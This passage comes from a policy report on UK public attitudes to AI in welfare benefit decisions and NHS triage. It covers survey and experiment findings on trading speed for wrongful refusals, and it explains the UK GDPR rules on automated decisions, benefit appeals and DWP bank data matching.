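Low income is also only a rough stand-in for claiming benefits, so researchers have to ask claimants themselves to learn what they think. Some pensioners and students have little money and never claim Universal Credit, while some working families above the low-income threshold depend on it.

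### Trading wrongful refusals for speed

Ipsos asked people to choose between human-led triage and AI tools, and stated a drawback of each. The respondents were members of KnowledgePanel, the random probability panel that the Health Foundation also used (Ipsos, *Attitudes to AI Wave 3* data tables, 2025). Neither the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey nor the government's tracker asked people to make the same choice about benefits.

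The nearest equivalent is *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025, *Nature Communications*), which reports three experimental studies on Prolific, an opt-in panel. Participants were told how much faster AI would be than public servants and how many more eligible people it would wrongly refuse.

| | US, February 2022 | UK, September 2022 | US, December 2024 |
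|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 987, of whom 20% claimed benefits | 1,462, of whom 48% claimed Universal Credit | 800, of whom 50% claimed benefits |
| Options | AI or a public servant | AI or a public servant | Two AI programs |
| Wait with public servants | 8 weeks | 4 weeks | 40 working days |
| Time saved by AI | 1 to 6 weeks | 0 to 3 weeks | 0% to 50% |
| Extra wrongful refusals | 5% to 30% | 0% to 20% | 0% to 50% |
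| Extra refusals accepted for speed | 2.4 points per week | 5 points per week | 0.2 points per 1% off the wait |

In the UK study, each participant saw all 20 combinations of speed and wrongful refusals in random order. After each one, they rated their preference from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI program). About half answered for themselves. Among the rest, claimants had to answer from the position of a taxpayer, and non-claimants from that of a claimant.

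The exchange rate comes from comparing how strongly each feature moves the ratings. If *s* is the rise in the rating for each week saved, and *r* is the fall for each additional percentage point of wrongful refusals, then

$$\text{extra refusals accepted per week saved}=\frac{s}{r}$$

Dong and colleagues report effects of 0.34 for speed and 0.44 for refusals in the UK, both in standard deviations. The levels in the experiment had standard deviations of 1.12 weeks and 7.07 points, so

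$$\frac{s}{r}=\frac{0.34/1.12}{0.44/7.07}\approx 4.9$$

or five points after rounding. Participants would on average rate an AI that saved a week and wrongly refused five more people in every hundred the same as one that was no faster and no less accurate than public servants.

When AI matched public servants on both speed and accuracy, the average rating was 45.4, slightly favouring public servants, with a margin of error of about two points. Trading a week of speed against five points of accuracy leaves the rating roughly the same, so people still lean towards a human.

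The 45.4 rating is the most direct evidence here that people in the UK prefer a human to make benefit decisions, and the preference is mild. It would probably be milder in the general population, because claimants were less keen on AI and made up nearly half of the sample. If one adult in ten were a claimant, and the gap between claimants and non-claimants at this combination matched the average gap, the rating would be between 47 and 48.

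The UK figure of five points per week is twice the US figure, but participants may have been thinking in proportions. A week is an eighth of the wait in the first US study and a quarter in the UK study. In both, people accepted about 0.2 points of extra refusals for each 1% off the wait, as they did in the third study. The higher UK figure therefore needn't mean that the British care less about wrongful refusals. A department that applied "five points per week" to a decision with a different waiting time could be badly wrong. Universal Credit also pays in arrears, so a faster decision would not necessarily bring the first payment forward.

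The wording of the refusals is also ambiguous. The paper describes the levels as, for example, "5% more false rejections than public servants". That could mean five more wrongful refusals for every hundred eligible claims, as the researchers interpret it, or 105 wrongful refusals where public servants would make 100. In a scheme with 100,000 eligible claims and a human error rate of 2%, the first reading gives 5,000 extra wrongful refusals and the second gives 100. Anyone who read it the second way accepted far less harm than the exchange rate suggests.

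### How claimants differ, and who can guess it

In the UK study, claimants rated AI 5.7 points lower than non-claimants on average. They rated it lower for all 20 combinations, by between 0.1 and 8.7 points. The gap in the first US study was 5.9 points. Individual ratings varied by much more than these gaps. When AI and public servants performed equally well, the standard deviation of the UK ratings was 28.7 points, so many claimants rated AI higher than the typical non-claimant did.

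In the third study, claimants were much less influenced by speed than non-claimants and slightly less sensitive to wrongful refusals. This suggests that claimants' greater wariness does not come from having more to lose from a wrongful refusal. The study was a conjoint experiment in which people chose between two AI programs 30 times. Cutting the wait by 50% raised a program's chance of being chosen by 19 percentage points among non-claimants, but by only 11 among claimants. The highest level of wrongful refusals lowered it by 64 points among non-claimants and 58 among claimants.

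Careless answers would have weakened both effects by a similar proportion, so they can't explain this pattern. Dong and colleagues suggest that claimants may care about other things that non-claimants fail to recognise. Two obvious candidates are being able to explain one's circumstances and having had a bad experience with the benefits office. The experiment varied neither, and researchers can't use rating scales to discover reasons they didn't think to include. Long interviews with claimants would be a better way to find those reasons.

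In the UK, participants who answered for the other group earned an extra 3p for every answer within five points of that group's true average. Claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings by 0.9 points, too little to distinguish from no error. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness to let AI decide by 4.2 points (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 5.7). Dong and colleagues found no credible evidence that non-claimants guessed better if they had claimed other benefits, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon.

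The contrast was less clear in the US. In the first study, where nobody was paid for accuracy, claimants' estimates were off by 4.8 points and non-claimants' by 6.4. In the conjoint experiment, claimants judged the importance of speed to non-claimants fairly well but underestimated the importance of accuracy, while non-claimants overestimated how much both mattered to claimants. The paper's claim that "Only claimants understand their own perspective" is too strong for errors of this size. The direction of the error still matters in practice, because officials and ministers who design a system by imagining themselves as claimants will tend to overestimate claimants' willingness to accept AI. The UK results give no reason to think that having claimed benefits long ago would correct this.

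### The appeal that changed little

Every combination in Dong and colleagues' UK study offered either a public servant or an AI program, so participants could not express a preference for having AI assess the claim and an official approve the result before it took effect.

A random half of the UK participants read that a claimant could appeal to public servants against the AI program's decision. These participants were more likely to believe that an appeal was possible, but their preference between AI and public servants did not change by a statistically significant amount.

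Appeals may still matter. The estimated effect was 0.03 (confidence interval −0.01 to 0.07), on a scale where the gap between claimants and non-claimants was 0.09. That gap was 5.7 points, so the appeal raised AI's rating by an estimated two points, and the data are compatible with a rise of just over four. The experiment rules out a large effect, but not one nearly as big as the gap between claimants and non-claimants.

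Someone can want a right of appeal against AI and still prefer an official to make the decision in the first place. The result is therefore compatible with the finding that 65% of people said appeals would make them more comfortable with AI. It is also compatible with the permit experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which removing the appeal lowered support for a system by 9 to 12 points. People in that experiment chose between two AI systems, so an appeal gave one of them an advantage. In the benefits experiment, the alternative was a public servant, whose decisions claimants can already dispute through mandatory reconsideration and a tribunal, so an appeal only brings AI level with the human on this point.

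Wrongful refusals also appear to affect trust in the government, as well as the choice of system. UK participants said how their trust would change if the government replaced some public servants with each AI program. The less they liked a program, the more trust they expected to lose, and this loss was more closely related to wrongful refusals than to speed. Participants were predicting their own reactions, but a department that saves a week by refusing more eligible people may make others afraid to claim.

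### Finding people who need help

The purpose of an AI system can matter more to people than how well it works. In August 2023 the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a government body, included a conjoint experiment in its regular tracker survey. CDEI's *Public attitudes to data and AI* reports the answers of 4,225 adults, recruited online to fill demographic quotas. Each chose one scenario from each of five pairs, and the scenarios differed in what the AI did, its benefit and its risk. Half of the respondents also read about a safeguard against the risk.

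The scores below are estimates of how likely people were to choose a scenario with each use of AI. A score of 50 is neutral.

| Use of AI | Risk only | Risk and safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cancer from an X-ray | 76.7 | 74.6 |
| Identifying people who need help with energy bills | 61.4 | 58.3 |
| Assessing eligibility for welfare benefits | 44.5 | 46.2 |
| Screening CVs | 40.4 | 42.1 |
| Marking homework | 33.2 | 34.2 |
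| Assessing the risk that someone will not repay a loan | 32.8 | 35.5 |

CDEI estimated that the AI's purpose accounted for more than 60% of people's choices, its risk for about 24% and its benefit for at most 15%. Telling people that AI could be faster, cheaper or more accurate than the alternatives made almost no difference.

The second and third uses in the table could both involve software that reads records of people's income and works out who should get money, yet people were clearly in favour of one and mildly against the other. A likely reason is that mistakes have different consequences. If the software overlooks a household that needs help with its energy bills, that household is no worse off than before. If it misjudges eligibility for a benefit, it turns down someone who applied. Looking for people in need also sounds like help, while assessing a claim sounds like suspicion. Timing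 may have contributed too, since respondents named the cost of living as one of the areas where data could do most good.

A pensioner whom the software overlooks will not know to ask for a review, which is a weakness of the popular use that the question does not cover. People may therefore care least about human review in the cases where review on request would work worst.

The tracker did not cover software that looks for fraud among claimants, as DWP's advances model does. The closest use it covered, assessing whether someone will fail to repay a loan, was one of the two least popular, well below welfare assessments. A year later, the Ada Lovelace Institute found the opposite order, with perceived benefits outweighing concerns for loan assessments and the reverse for welfare assessments. CDEI asked people where they would rather see AI used, while the later survey asked them to judge each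 use separately, so neither order is a reliable guide to how people would feel about fraud detection.

The Tony Blair Institute's *What the UK thinks about AI*, which draws on the same fieldwork as Ipsos's triage question, concludes from earlier surveys that people feel more positive about well-defined uses with tangible benefits. This fits attitudes to cancer detection better than attitudes to welfare eligibility, which is also a well-defined use and one that just over half the public could see would speed up decisions. In the US conjoint study, claimants gave less weight to speed than non-claimants did, which suggests that the benefit also has to matter to the people affected.

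People's views probably also depend on who runs the system. In the tracker's next round, *Public attitudes to data and AI* (2024) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), 85% of online respondents trusted the NHS to act in their best interest and 38% trusted the government to do so. People who dislike AI in benefit decisions may object more to the government than to the software, so a check by a government employee might not reassure them. People are less wary when the question is general. In a survey of 30,698 adults that ended in March 2026, DSIT (2026) found that 77% were comfortable with the government using the data it collects to make better decisions and deliver services. That figure is weak evidence of attitudes to benefit decisions, where what is better for the Treasury may be worse for the claimant.

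### A human who is responsible

Two of the tracker's six safeguards involved people's ability to hold someone to account. "A human is always responsible for the decisions made" scored 56.8, the highest of the six, and a choice to appeal scored 51.4, close to neutral.

CDEI compares these scores with those of respondents who read only about the corresponding risk. The score for uncertainty about who is responsible rose from 50.8 to 56.8 when the safeguard was included, while the score for decisions that are difficult to challenge fell from 52.3 to 51.4 when people also read about appeals. The six scores average about 50 in each half of the sample, so when one rises, others must fall. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that the right to appeal put people off. The scores rank the safeguards against each other and can't show whether any of them made AI more acceptable overall.

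The ranking still shows that respondents put human responsibility ahead of explanations, data security and action against bias. Human responsibility does not require human review, however, because a senior official can be responsible for a million decisions without reading any of them. Respondents also gave one set of answers for all six uses, so their preference for a responsible human may reflect their views on cancer scans as much as their views on benefits.

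### Left, right and the purpose of welfare

Opinion on AI in benefit decisions follows political lines more closely than opinion on most other uses. Sippy and colleagues compared the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian third. These are the average net scores for the welfare use:

| Group | Net score |
|---|---|
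| Left-wing | −0.6 |
| Right-wing | +0.2 |
| Libertarian | −0.5 |
| Authoritarian | +0.2 |

The gap of 0.8 between people on the left and right was the widest for any of the eight uses of AI, slightly wider than the gap for facial recognition in policing. For cancer scans, the gap was 0.1. Political views were still related to the welfare score after the researchers allowed for income, age, education, ethnicity and digital skills, but all of these together explained only 9% of the variation in people's scores.

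More people in the left-wing group than in the right-wing group worried that AI would be less accurate than welfare officers (43% against 28%), that it would discriminate (23% against 8%) and that it would lead to job losses (50% against 38%). The right-wing group was somewhat more likely to expect faster decisions (55% against 49%).

Sippy and colleagues had expected people on the right to be more supportive because automated rules may be more likely to be enforced. If that explains their support, people who call AI in benefits "beneficial" may want opposite things from it. One might want people who have lost their jobs to be paid sooner, while another wants the software to catch claimants who are not entitled to the money. They would give the same survey answer but disagree about whether an official should be able to overrule a refusal.

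The left-wing and right-wing groups agree more about regulation. Laws that prohibit some uses of AI and guide the rest would make 76% of the left-wing group and 70% of the right-wing group more comfortable. That question covered AI in general, and people who agree on the need for a law may still disagree about what it should require of DWP.

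## What data protection law requires when a decision is automated

The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), which already applies to DWP and the NHS, allows software to make most decisions without a human check before they take effect, provided that the person affected can find out about the decision, respond to it and have a human review it. The conditions are stricter when the decision uses sensitive data such as health records, so triage is more tightly regulated than many benefit claims.

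### What is in force

Section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026 brought the new articles fully into force on 5 February 2026. The old safeguards still apply to automated decisions made before that date.

The regulator's interpretation is less settled. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published draft guidance on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the previous guidance remains available until the final version is ready. In *AI and recruitment*, the law firm Edwin Coe expected that version later in 2026, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming".

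A statutory code of practice will follow, and the regulator was collecting evidence for it until 20 November (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The regulator will take the code into account when it enforces the law, whereas the draft guidance only gives its current interpretation of the law. The government's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced the handover on 30 September, which changed the regulator's name but not its role or powers.

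### How the 2025 Act changed the rule

The old Article 22, which Fieldfisher's *Article 22* reproduces, gave people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation could still make such a decision if it was necessary for a contract with the person, if UK law required or authorised it and laid down safeguards, or if the person explicitly consented.

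The new Articles reverse the previous default by allowing an organisation to make a significant decision by software alone unless a specific restriction applies. The organisation must offer safeguards whenever it does so. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, says organisations gain flexibility and that automation can make decisions faster and more consistent.

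While the bill was before Parliament, critics objected that it took away the right for every decision that doesn't use sensitive data. They also thought the government had missed a chance to strengthen the safeguards, and they disliked the powers the bill gave ministers. The Secretary of State can make regulations under Article 22D that define what counts as meaningful human involvement in particular cases. A minister could use this power to rule out a quick click on "approve" or to accept it as enough. Both Houses of Parliament would have to approve the regulations.

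The first objection applies more strongly to private companies than to DWP. The old Article already allowed automated decisions that UK law authorised, and DWP has a statutory power to decide benefit claims by computer. Benefit claimants have therefore lost less protection than job applicants, because employers seldom had such a power. The objection to ministers' powers matters equally for both groups, because those powers affect what counts as human involvement, and everything else in these Articles depends on that.

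### Is there a decision about a person?

Two cases show how the tests work. In the first, Alex answers questions about his cough in the NHS App, which sends him to a pharmacy without any clinician seeing his answers. In the second, which is hypothetical, a woman who has just lost her job claims Universal Credit. DWP's software refuses the claim because it infers from her records that she lives with a partner who earns too much.

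An official first has to ask whether the software made a decision. The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) defines a decision in automated decision-making (ADM) broadly, as a conclusion that follows some analysis and may influence what happens next or engage someone's rights. Software that only applies a simple rule set by a human doesn't make a decision of its own. For example, if a business chooses which payment cards to accept, the system that rejects other cards is just carrying out that choice.

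Both cases pass this test, since the app evaluates Alex's answers and DWP's software draws a conclusion about the claimant's home life. It is less clear whether simpler systems do. If an NHS form sends everyone who ticks "chest pain" to acute care, the practice could argue that a person made that decision when writing the form. DWP could argue the same about a program that refuses anyone who declares savings above the legal limit. If that argument succeeded, the claimant would have none of the safeguards in these Articles, although a wrong refusal would harm her just as much.

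The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) says that a system doesn't need AI or a complex algorithm to fall within the rules on automated decision-making. It is therefore unclear how complex a set of fixed rules must be before applying it counts as analysis, and applying the fixed rules behind NHS 111 might or might not count.

### Is the effect significant?

Article 22A covers decisions that have a legal effect on someone or a "similarly significant effect". A refusal of Universal Credit qualifies. The ICO lists approving or refusing a benefit as a legal effect, and adds that the amount someone receives could affect whether they can rent a home.

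Article 22A covers approvals as well as refusals. The 2025 Act's parallel rules for law enforcement cover only *adverse* effects, but Article 22A does not include that word. DWP approves some advances automatically. If those approvals are solely automated decisions under Article 22A, the claimants are entitled to the safeguards even though they got the money. Few people will contest a payment, so the main practical effect would be that DWP has to tell claimants about the decision.

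DWP might argue that the advances model falls under the law enforcement rules because it is used to detect fraud. Those rules let an authority withhold the usual safeguards when necessary to avoid prejudicing the detection of crime, among other reasons. If it does so, the authority must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. In one respect this is better for the claimant than Article 22C, because someone must look at the case again even if the claimant doesn't ask.

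It is unsettled whether sending Alex to a pharmacy is a significant decision. In one example in the ICO's draft, a hospital's software sorts incoming patients by urgency, and the rules apply if no person is meaningfully involved. But that software determines when patients are treated, while the app leaves Alex free to ring his practice, so its result could be seen as only a recommendation. The ICO says a video service's suggestions about what to watch are less likely to be significant.

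There are also good arguments for treating triage advice as a significant decision. The draft guidance tells organisations to consider effects on health, access to essential services and people's behaviour. *New ICO guidance on ADM*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, suggests that the draft's new examples could bring a broader set of decisions within the rules. One example is a recommendation system that nudges teenagers towards unhealthy eating. If that can be significant, so can telling a recent smoker with a worsening cough that he doesn't need a doctor.

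The answer probably depends on what the app does with Alex's request. If it closes the request, or puts him at the back of the queue when he rings, the result restricts his access to care. If he can tap "I still want to see a GP" and get the same appointment as before, the result is closer to advice.

Until a court settles the point, an NHS body can follow the ICO's advice. When similar decisions affect some people significantly and others hardly at all, the ICO says that an organisation should apply the safeguards to everyone unless it can confidently tell the two groups apart. A triage tool cannot do this reliably, because its dangerous mistakes occur when it puts patients in the wrong group. Under this advice, every result that sends a patient to a pharmacy should come with the safeguards. The advice is not binding, though. Rijo explains that the ICO uses "must", "should" and "could" to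 separate legal requirements from good practice.

### Was a person meaningfully involved?

A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of, for example, a person's health, reliability or economic situation.

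The ICO's draft says more. The involvement must be active, and it must come before the organisation applies the decision, while the person can still change it. That person should:

- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change it
- understand the system's logic, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision.

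A person should review every decision, and the organisation should keep a record of each review. Spot checks are not enough, because they leave some decisions with no human involvement.

Designing the system or entering the data isn't enough human involvement either. A triage result therefore doesn't become a human decision because a receptionist typed the caller's answers into the software, or because a GP set up the routing rules in Smart Triage last spring. By contrast, the ICO accepts that a human made the decision when an HR manager reviews the data from an automated clocking-in system before deciding to warn an employee about lateness.

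The clinician at Wealden Ridge who reads the AI summary and chooses the next step is probably involved enough, but a GP who approves a suggested result after a glance may not be. The draft sets no minimum time, so what the GP looked at matters more than how long she took. If she saw only the software's urgency rating, she could hardly have considered the data behind it.

Human involvement can also vary between people in the same process. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* gives a recruitment example in which a hiring manager weighs up a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another with a click because of a low automated score. Only the first decision has meaningful human involvement. Similarly, if a GP in triage studied the urgent cases but approved the rest without considering them, the decisions to send patients to the pharmacy would be solely automated.

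Organisations may not recognise that their decisions are automated. According to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, many employers told the ICO that their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when often no one was meaningfully involved. The ICO's impact assessment cites a government survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, and 67% reported significant checking. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may be lower.

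For advances, there is a strong case that the DWP employee who handles a referral is meaningfully involved, because the employee reviews the information and decides without seeing the model's score. But the referral results from profiling and delays payment by a median of one day. Under the ICO's broad definition of a decision, the referral could count as a separate decision that no human makes. Whether a day's delay is significant would depend on the claimant's situation, but it could be for someone with no money for food.

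### Does it use health data?

Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions that rely "entirely or partly" on special category data. Special category data is personal information that the law treats as especially sensitive, including data about health, ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation. The ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (2026) says that the restriction applies even if a decision uses only a small amount of this data. Inferred information can also count as special category data if the organisation intends to make the inference or treats someone differently because of it.

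Alex's answers about his cough are health data, so Article 22B applies if the pharmacy result is a significant decision. The refused claimant's case may involve only addresses and earnings, and then Article 22B wouldn't apply. It would apply if DWP's software also used her statement that she is too ill to work. The ICO gives the example of a company that compares bank accounts and other records to find fraud. The company doesn't set out to use sensitive data, but it compares so many records that it finds some information about health and trade union membership, so it has to meet the conditions.

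An organisation can satisfy Article 22B in one of two ways. It can base the decision entirely on data whose use the person has explicitly consented to. Alternatively, it can show both that the processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest and that either the decision is necessary for a contract with the person or the law requires or authorises it.

The ICO's *How do we carry out ADM lawfully?* (2026) advises public bodies to avoid relying on consent, because people may feel that they have no choice. Alex can ring his practice instead, but that would give him a real choice only if ringing gave him equally good access to care and the receptionist didn't enter his answers into the same software. If the tool also read his medical record, his consent would have to cover that as well.

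The ICO gives an example of a healthcare provider that uses automated triage under a contract. The example fits a private company that sells remote consultations, but NHS patients don't normally have a contract with their practice.

Under the ICO's draft, a general statutory or common law power can give an organisation enough legal authority to automate a decision if automation is the most reasonable and proportionate way to achieve the purpose. The law doesn't have to mention automation. The organisation must also identify one of 23 substantial public interest conditions.

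The ICO's *What are the rules on special category data?* lists ten grounds for using such data, including separate ones for health care and social security. An NHS body or DWP may properly rely on these two for its ordinary work, but neither satisfies Article 22B, which specifies the substantial public interest ground. A supplier's assurance that a practice "already has a lawful basis for health data" therefore doesn't show that an automated decision meets Article 22B.

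It is uncertain how much this restricts the NHS. An NHS body can easily identify its power to provide care, so the argument will be about whether leaving out the clinician is proportionate. Wealden Ridge counts against leaving them out, because a practice there used the tool with a clinician reviewing the results. An NHS body might answer that it could not staff such reviews for every app user, or that human review is no less intrusive because another person then reads the patient's health data.

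If the decision is significant and no condition fits, the NHS body must meaningfully involve a person before the decision takes effect. This is the closest Articles 22A to 22D come to requiring human review in advance.

### Which legal basis applies?

Every use of personal data also needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR. For both the NHS and DWP, this will usually be "public task", which covers work the law gives to a public body. The ICO says the body must identify the task or power and show that automation is necessary for it. Greater speed or consistency does not by itself make automation necessary. DWP would have to explain why it could not reasonably decide a claim in a less intrusive way.

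Public authorities can't use "legitimate interests" as their legal basis for official tasks. Article 22B also prohibits significant, solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes for which an organisation needn't weigh the effect on the people concerned.

When an organisation relies on public task as its lawful basis, people have a right to object to the use of their data. This right is weaker than the opt-out from AI triage that most people in the King's College London survey wanted, because the organisation can refuse an objection if it has compelling grounds to continue.

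### Which safeguards follow?

If a significant decision is based on personal data and solely automated, Article 22C requires the organisation responsible for the data to give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the decision. A spot check or a general privacy notice is not enough to meet these duties.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) says the information must help the person understand the particular decision, how the organisation reached it and what its effect is. Suppose DWP's software flags a claimant as living with a partner because a man's bank account is registered at her address. She needs to know this to reply that he is her brother. A letter saying only that "household circumstances" affected the outcome would not tell her what to dispute. For Alex, the message should give the factors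 that led to him being sent to the pharmacy, such as the length of his cough, and explain how he can have a clinician look at his answers.

Human intervention means review on request. The reviewer should have authority to change the decision, access to all the relevant data the system used, and training in the system's limitations. They should also consider any new evidence, so merely rerunning the claimant's details through the software would not be a proper review. The ICO wants organisations to track the results of these reviews, because frequent reversals may indicate a problem with the system.

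The ICO says the organisation must respond without undue delay and within a month at the latest. It can take two more months if the request is complex or the person has made several. Even a month may be too long for the claimant, who may have rent due sooner, and for Alex, who may need an answer the same day. To get one in time, Alex would have to rely mostly on the requirement to respond "without undue delay". Ministers could set a shorter deadline for triage, since Article 22D lets them specify how and when organisations provide the safeguards.

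Breaches of Articles 22B and 22C fall into the higher of the UK GDPR's two bands of fines.

### Review before or after the decision

The ICO calls a person's part in making a decision "human involvement" and a person's later review of it "human intervention". Because the terms are so similar, an organisation can easily promise one but provide the other.

| | Human involvement | Human intervention |
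|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before the decision takes effect | After the software has decided |
| Cases covered | Every decision that the organisation wants to treat as human | Those in which the person asks |
| Who starts it | The organisation | The patient or claimant |
| Legal effect | The decision is not solely automated, so Articles 22B and 22C don't apply | The decision remains solely automated, and Article 22C requires the organisation to offer the review |

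Suppose an app sends 1,000 patients to a pharmacy, but 20 of them should have seen a GP. If a clinician spent three minutes checking each result beforehand, the work would take 50 hours and give the clinician a chance to catch all 20 mistakes. If instead one patient in ten asked for a review afterwards, the work would take five hours. But if patients with wrong results were no more likely to ask than the others, the clinician would see only two of the 20 mistakes. Patients who get worse may be more likely to ask, but by then the delay has done some harm.

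The staff check that people favoured in the Health Foundation's experiment is closer to human involvement than to human intervention. Article 22C gives them human intervention, but only if they ask for it.

Once a clinician has been meaningfully involved in a decision, Article 22C no longer gives the patient a right to contest the result or to have someone else review it. A policymaker who wants both a human check before the decision and a review on request afterwards can't rely on these Articles for both.

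### The EU's different approach

The employment law firm Littler describes the UK's change as a significant shift away from the EU's approach to automated decisions. The EU has also passed the AI Act, which regulates both AI systems as products and the organisations that use them. Its high-risk categories include systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, and systems that triage emergency patients. The first would cover software that refused a benefit claim. An app that sends someone with a cough to a pharmacy fits the emergency category less well, though one that also decides who should go to A&E fits better.

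Suppliers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, stay alert to automation bias, and override an output or stop the system. Organisations that use the systems must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Unlike Article 22C, the Act requires oversight even if no patient or claimant complains, but for benefits and triage it does not require a person to approve every output.

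The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so a UK supplier that sells to EU health services or benefits agencies should check the amended timetable.

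## What benefits law and NHS rules add

Benefits law lets a claimant who is refused Universal Credit ask for a reconsideration and then appeal to an independent tribunal. She has these rights whether an official or a computer refused her, so she doesn't first need to prove that software made the decision. Alex has no comparable right in the NHS, where the rules apply to the company that makes the triage software, the practice that uses it and the clinicians who work with it. Those rules can make human review likely, or even a condition of using a product, but they don't entitle Alex to it.

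### A computer may decide a claim

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows officers to make decisions on benefits, including Universal Credit, on behalf of the Secretary of State. It also allows a computer to make these decisions if such an officer is responsible for its operation, but the officer does not have to read the claim.

Parliament passed the section long before DWP had machine learning models, but its wording does not distinguish a program that adds up allowances from a model trained on past claims. The section requires an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation but does not require the officer to understand it. A claimant's lawyer would therefore have a weak argument that no officer can be "responsible" for a model whose results the officer cannot explain.

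Section 2 allows DWP to decide by computer, but it doesn't protect a wrong decision on appeal. DWP's software might refuse the woman's claim because it infers that she lives with a partner. Whether two people count as a couple depends on their whole relationship, including whether they share a household, support each other financially and present themselves as a couple. If the software looked only at two matching addresses, it would have applied the wrong test, and she would win her appeal on that ground.

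### Reconsideration and appeal

She normally has one month from the date of the decision to ask for mandatory reconsideration, or slightly longer if she first asks for written reasons. DWP can accept a request up to a year late if she has a good explanation. It has no legal deadline for looking at the decision again, and it can raise, lower or confirm the award.

That open-ended wait can block access to the tribunal. In 2020 the High Court ruled that DWP could not require some claimants of Employment and Support Allowance, a sickness benefit, to seek reconsideration before appealing. These claimants could receive payments while they appealed, but not while they waited for DWP to reconsider.

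The 1998 Act doesn't clearly guarantee that a human will carry out the reconsideration. A reconsideration is a decision by the Secretary of State, so section 2 seems wide enough to let a computer make it. If the original decision was significant and solely automated, data protection law requires human intervention on request. If an official made the original decision, that safeguard doesn't apply, and the claimant depends on DWP's practice of giving the case to another official.

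The tribunal is certain to involve people. The claimant has one month from the reconsideration notice to appeal, and this can again be extended by up to a year. A judge, who in some cases sits with a doctor and a disability specialist, looks at the facts afresh and can replace DWP's decision. The claimant can attend and explain her circumstances, which many respondents in the Ada Lovelace and Turing survey feared AI would overlook.

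Tribunals often disagree with DWP. Claimants won roughly six in ten of the benefit appeals that reached a hearing in 2024, according to Ministry of Justice figures. The share was about two-thirds for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, and closer to half for Universal Credit. Reconsideration changes a smaller share of decisions, roughly one in four or five for PIP in the same period.

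These figures are not error rates for DWP as a whole or for its software, because people with strong cases are more likely to persist and tribunals often hear evidence that DWP never saw. They also leave out people who give up. Suppose software wrongly refuses 1,000 claimants, 300 ask for reconsideration and DWP corrects 150 of those decisions. If 75 of the other 150 then appeal and win, 225 people get their money and 775 do not.

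Advances are a gap in this system. DWP's transparency record says claimants can appeal, but the appeal regulations exclude payments on account, the legal category that includes advances. A claimant who is refused an advance can ask DWP to reconsider or can apply again. After that, she would have to seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and hardly anyone who needs £300 for food this week will do that.

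### What has to happen after a data match

The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025, which became law on 2 December 2025, lets DWP look for incorrect payments through banks. DWP can use an "eligibility verification notice" to ask a bank to find accounts that receive certain benefits and meet criteria set by DWP, which could include savings above the £16,000 limit for Universal Credit. The bank returns limited details about the account and its holder, but not a list of transactions.

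A match of this kind is only a reason to look further. The bank's data doesn't show whether an account with £18,000 in it belongs to someone who has broken the rules or to someone who is looking after her mother's money, which doesn't count as her own savings.

Ministers assured Parliament that a member of DWP staff would always take part in decisions after a match. That assurance doesn't create a legal duty, and a later minister can change the practice, although a court may sometimes use a minister's statement to interpret an ambiguous law. DWP changes awards using the decision-making powers in the 1998 Act, and section 2 allows a computer to exercise those powers unless another provision rules that out. A claimant can therefore rely on the assurance only as far as the wording of the 2025 Act or its codes supports it.

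The Act requires DWP to issue a code of practice on the bank notices and an independent person to review how DWP uses them. Separate provisions let DWP recover debts directly from bank accounts, but it must first consider information about the account, tell the person what it intends to do and consider any reply. The person can then ask for a review and appeal to a tribunal. These steps come before the money leaves the account, so they protect people better than a right to complain later.

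A code has more weight than a speech because DWP would need a good reason to depart from its own code, and a court could ask what that reason was. Its drafters could turn the ministers' assurance into a usable rule by specifying which official must examine a match, what evidence they must consult and which actions must wait for that review.

Those actions should include suspending payments. DWP can suspend payments while it investigates doubts about a claim, and the claimant cannot appeal against the suspension itself. A rule requiring a human to "decide the award" would still let the department stop payments before a person had looked at the case.

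HM Revenue and Customs showed in 2025 how much harm this can do. It matched its records with travel data, a process that needed no AI, and stopped child benefit for more than 20,000 families who appeared to have left the country. Many had only been on holiday and had come home by a route the data missed.

### Discretion and equality

Public bodies also have duties that judges developed case by case, including the duty not to fetter their discretion. If the law gives officials a choice, they may follow a policy, but they must remain willing to consider exceptions.

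This matters less for Universal Credit awards than for advances, because fixed rules decide most awards. An official can't waive the savings limit for a sympathetic claimant, but the regulations say that DWP *may* pay an advance. If software refused every request for an advance above a certain risk score, nobody would consider exceptions, and the refusals would be open to challenge. DWP now has an employee handle high-risk requests, which avoids this problem if the employee is free to approve them.

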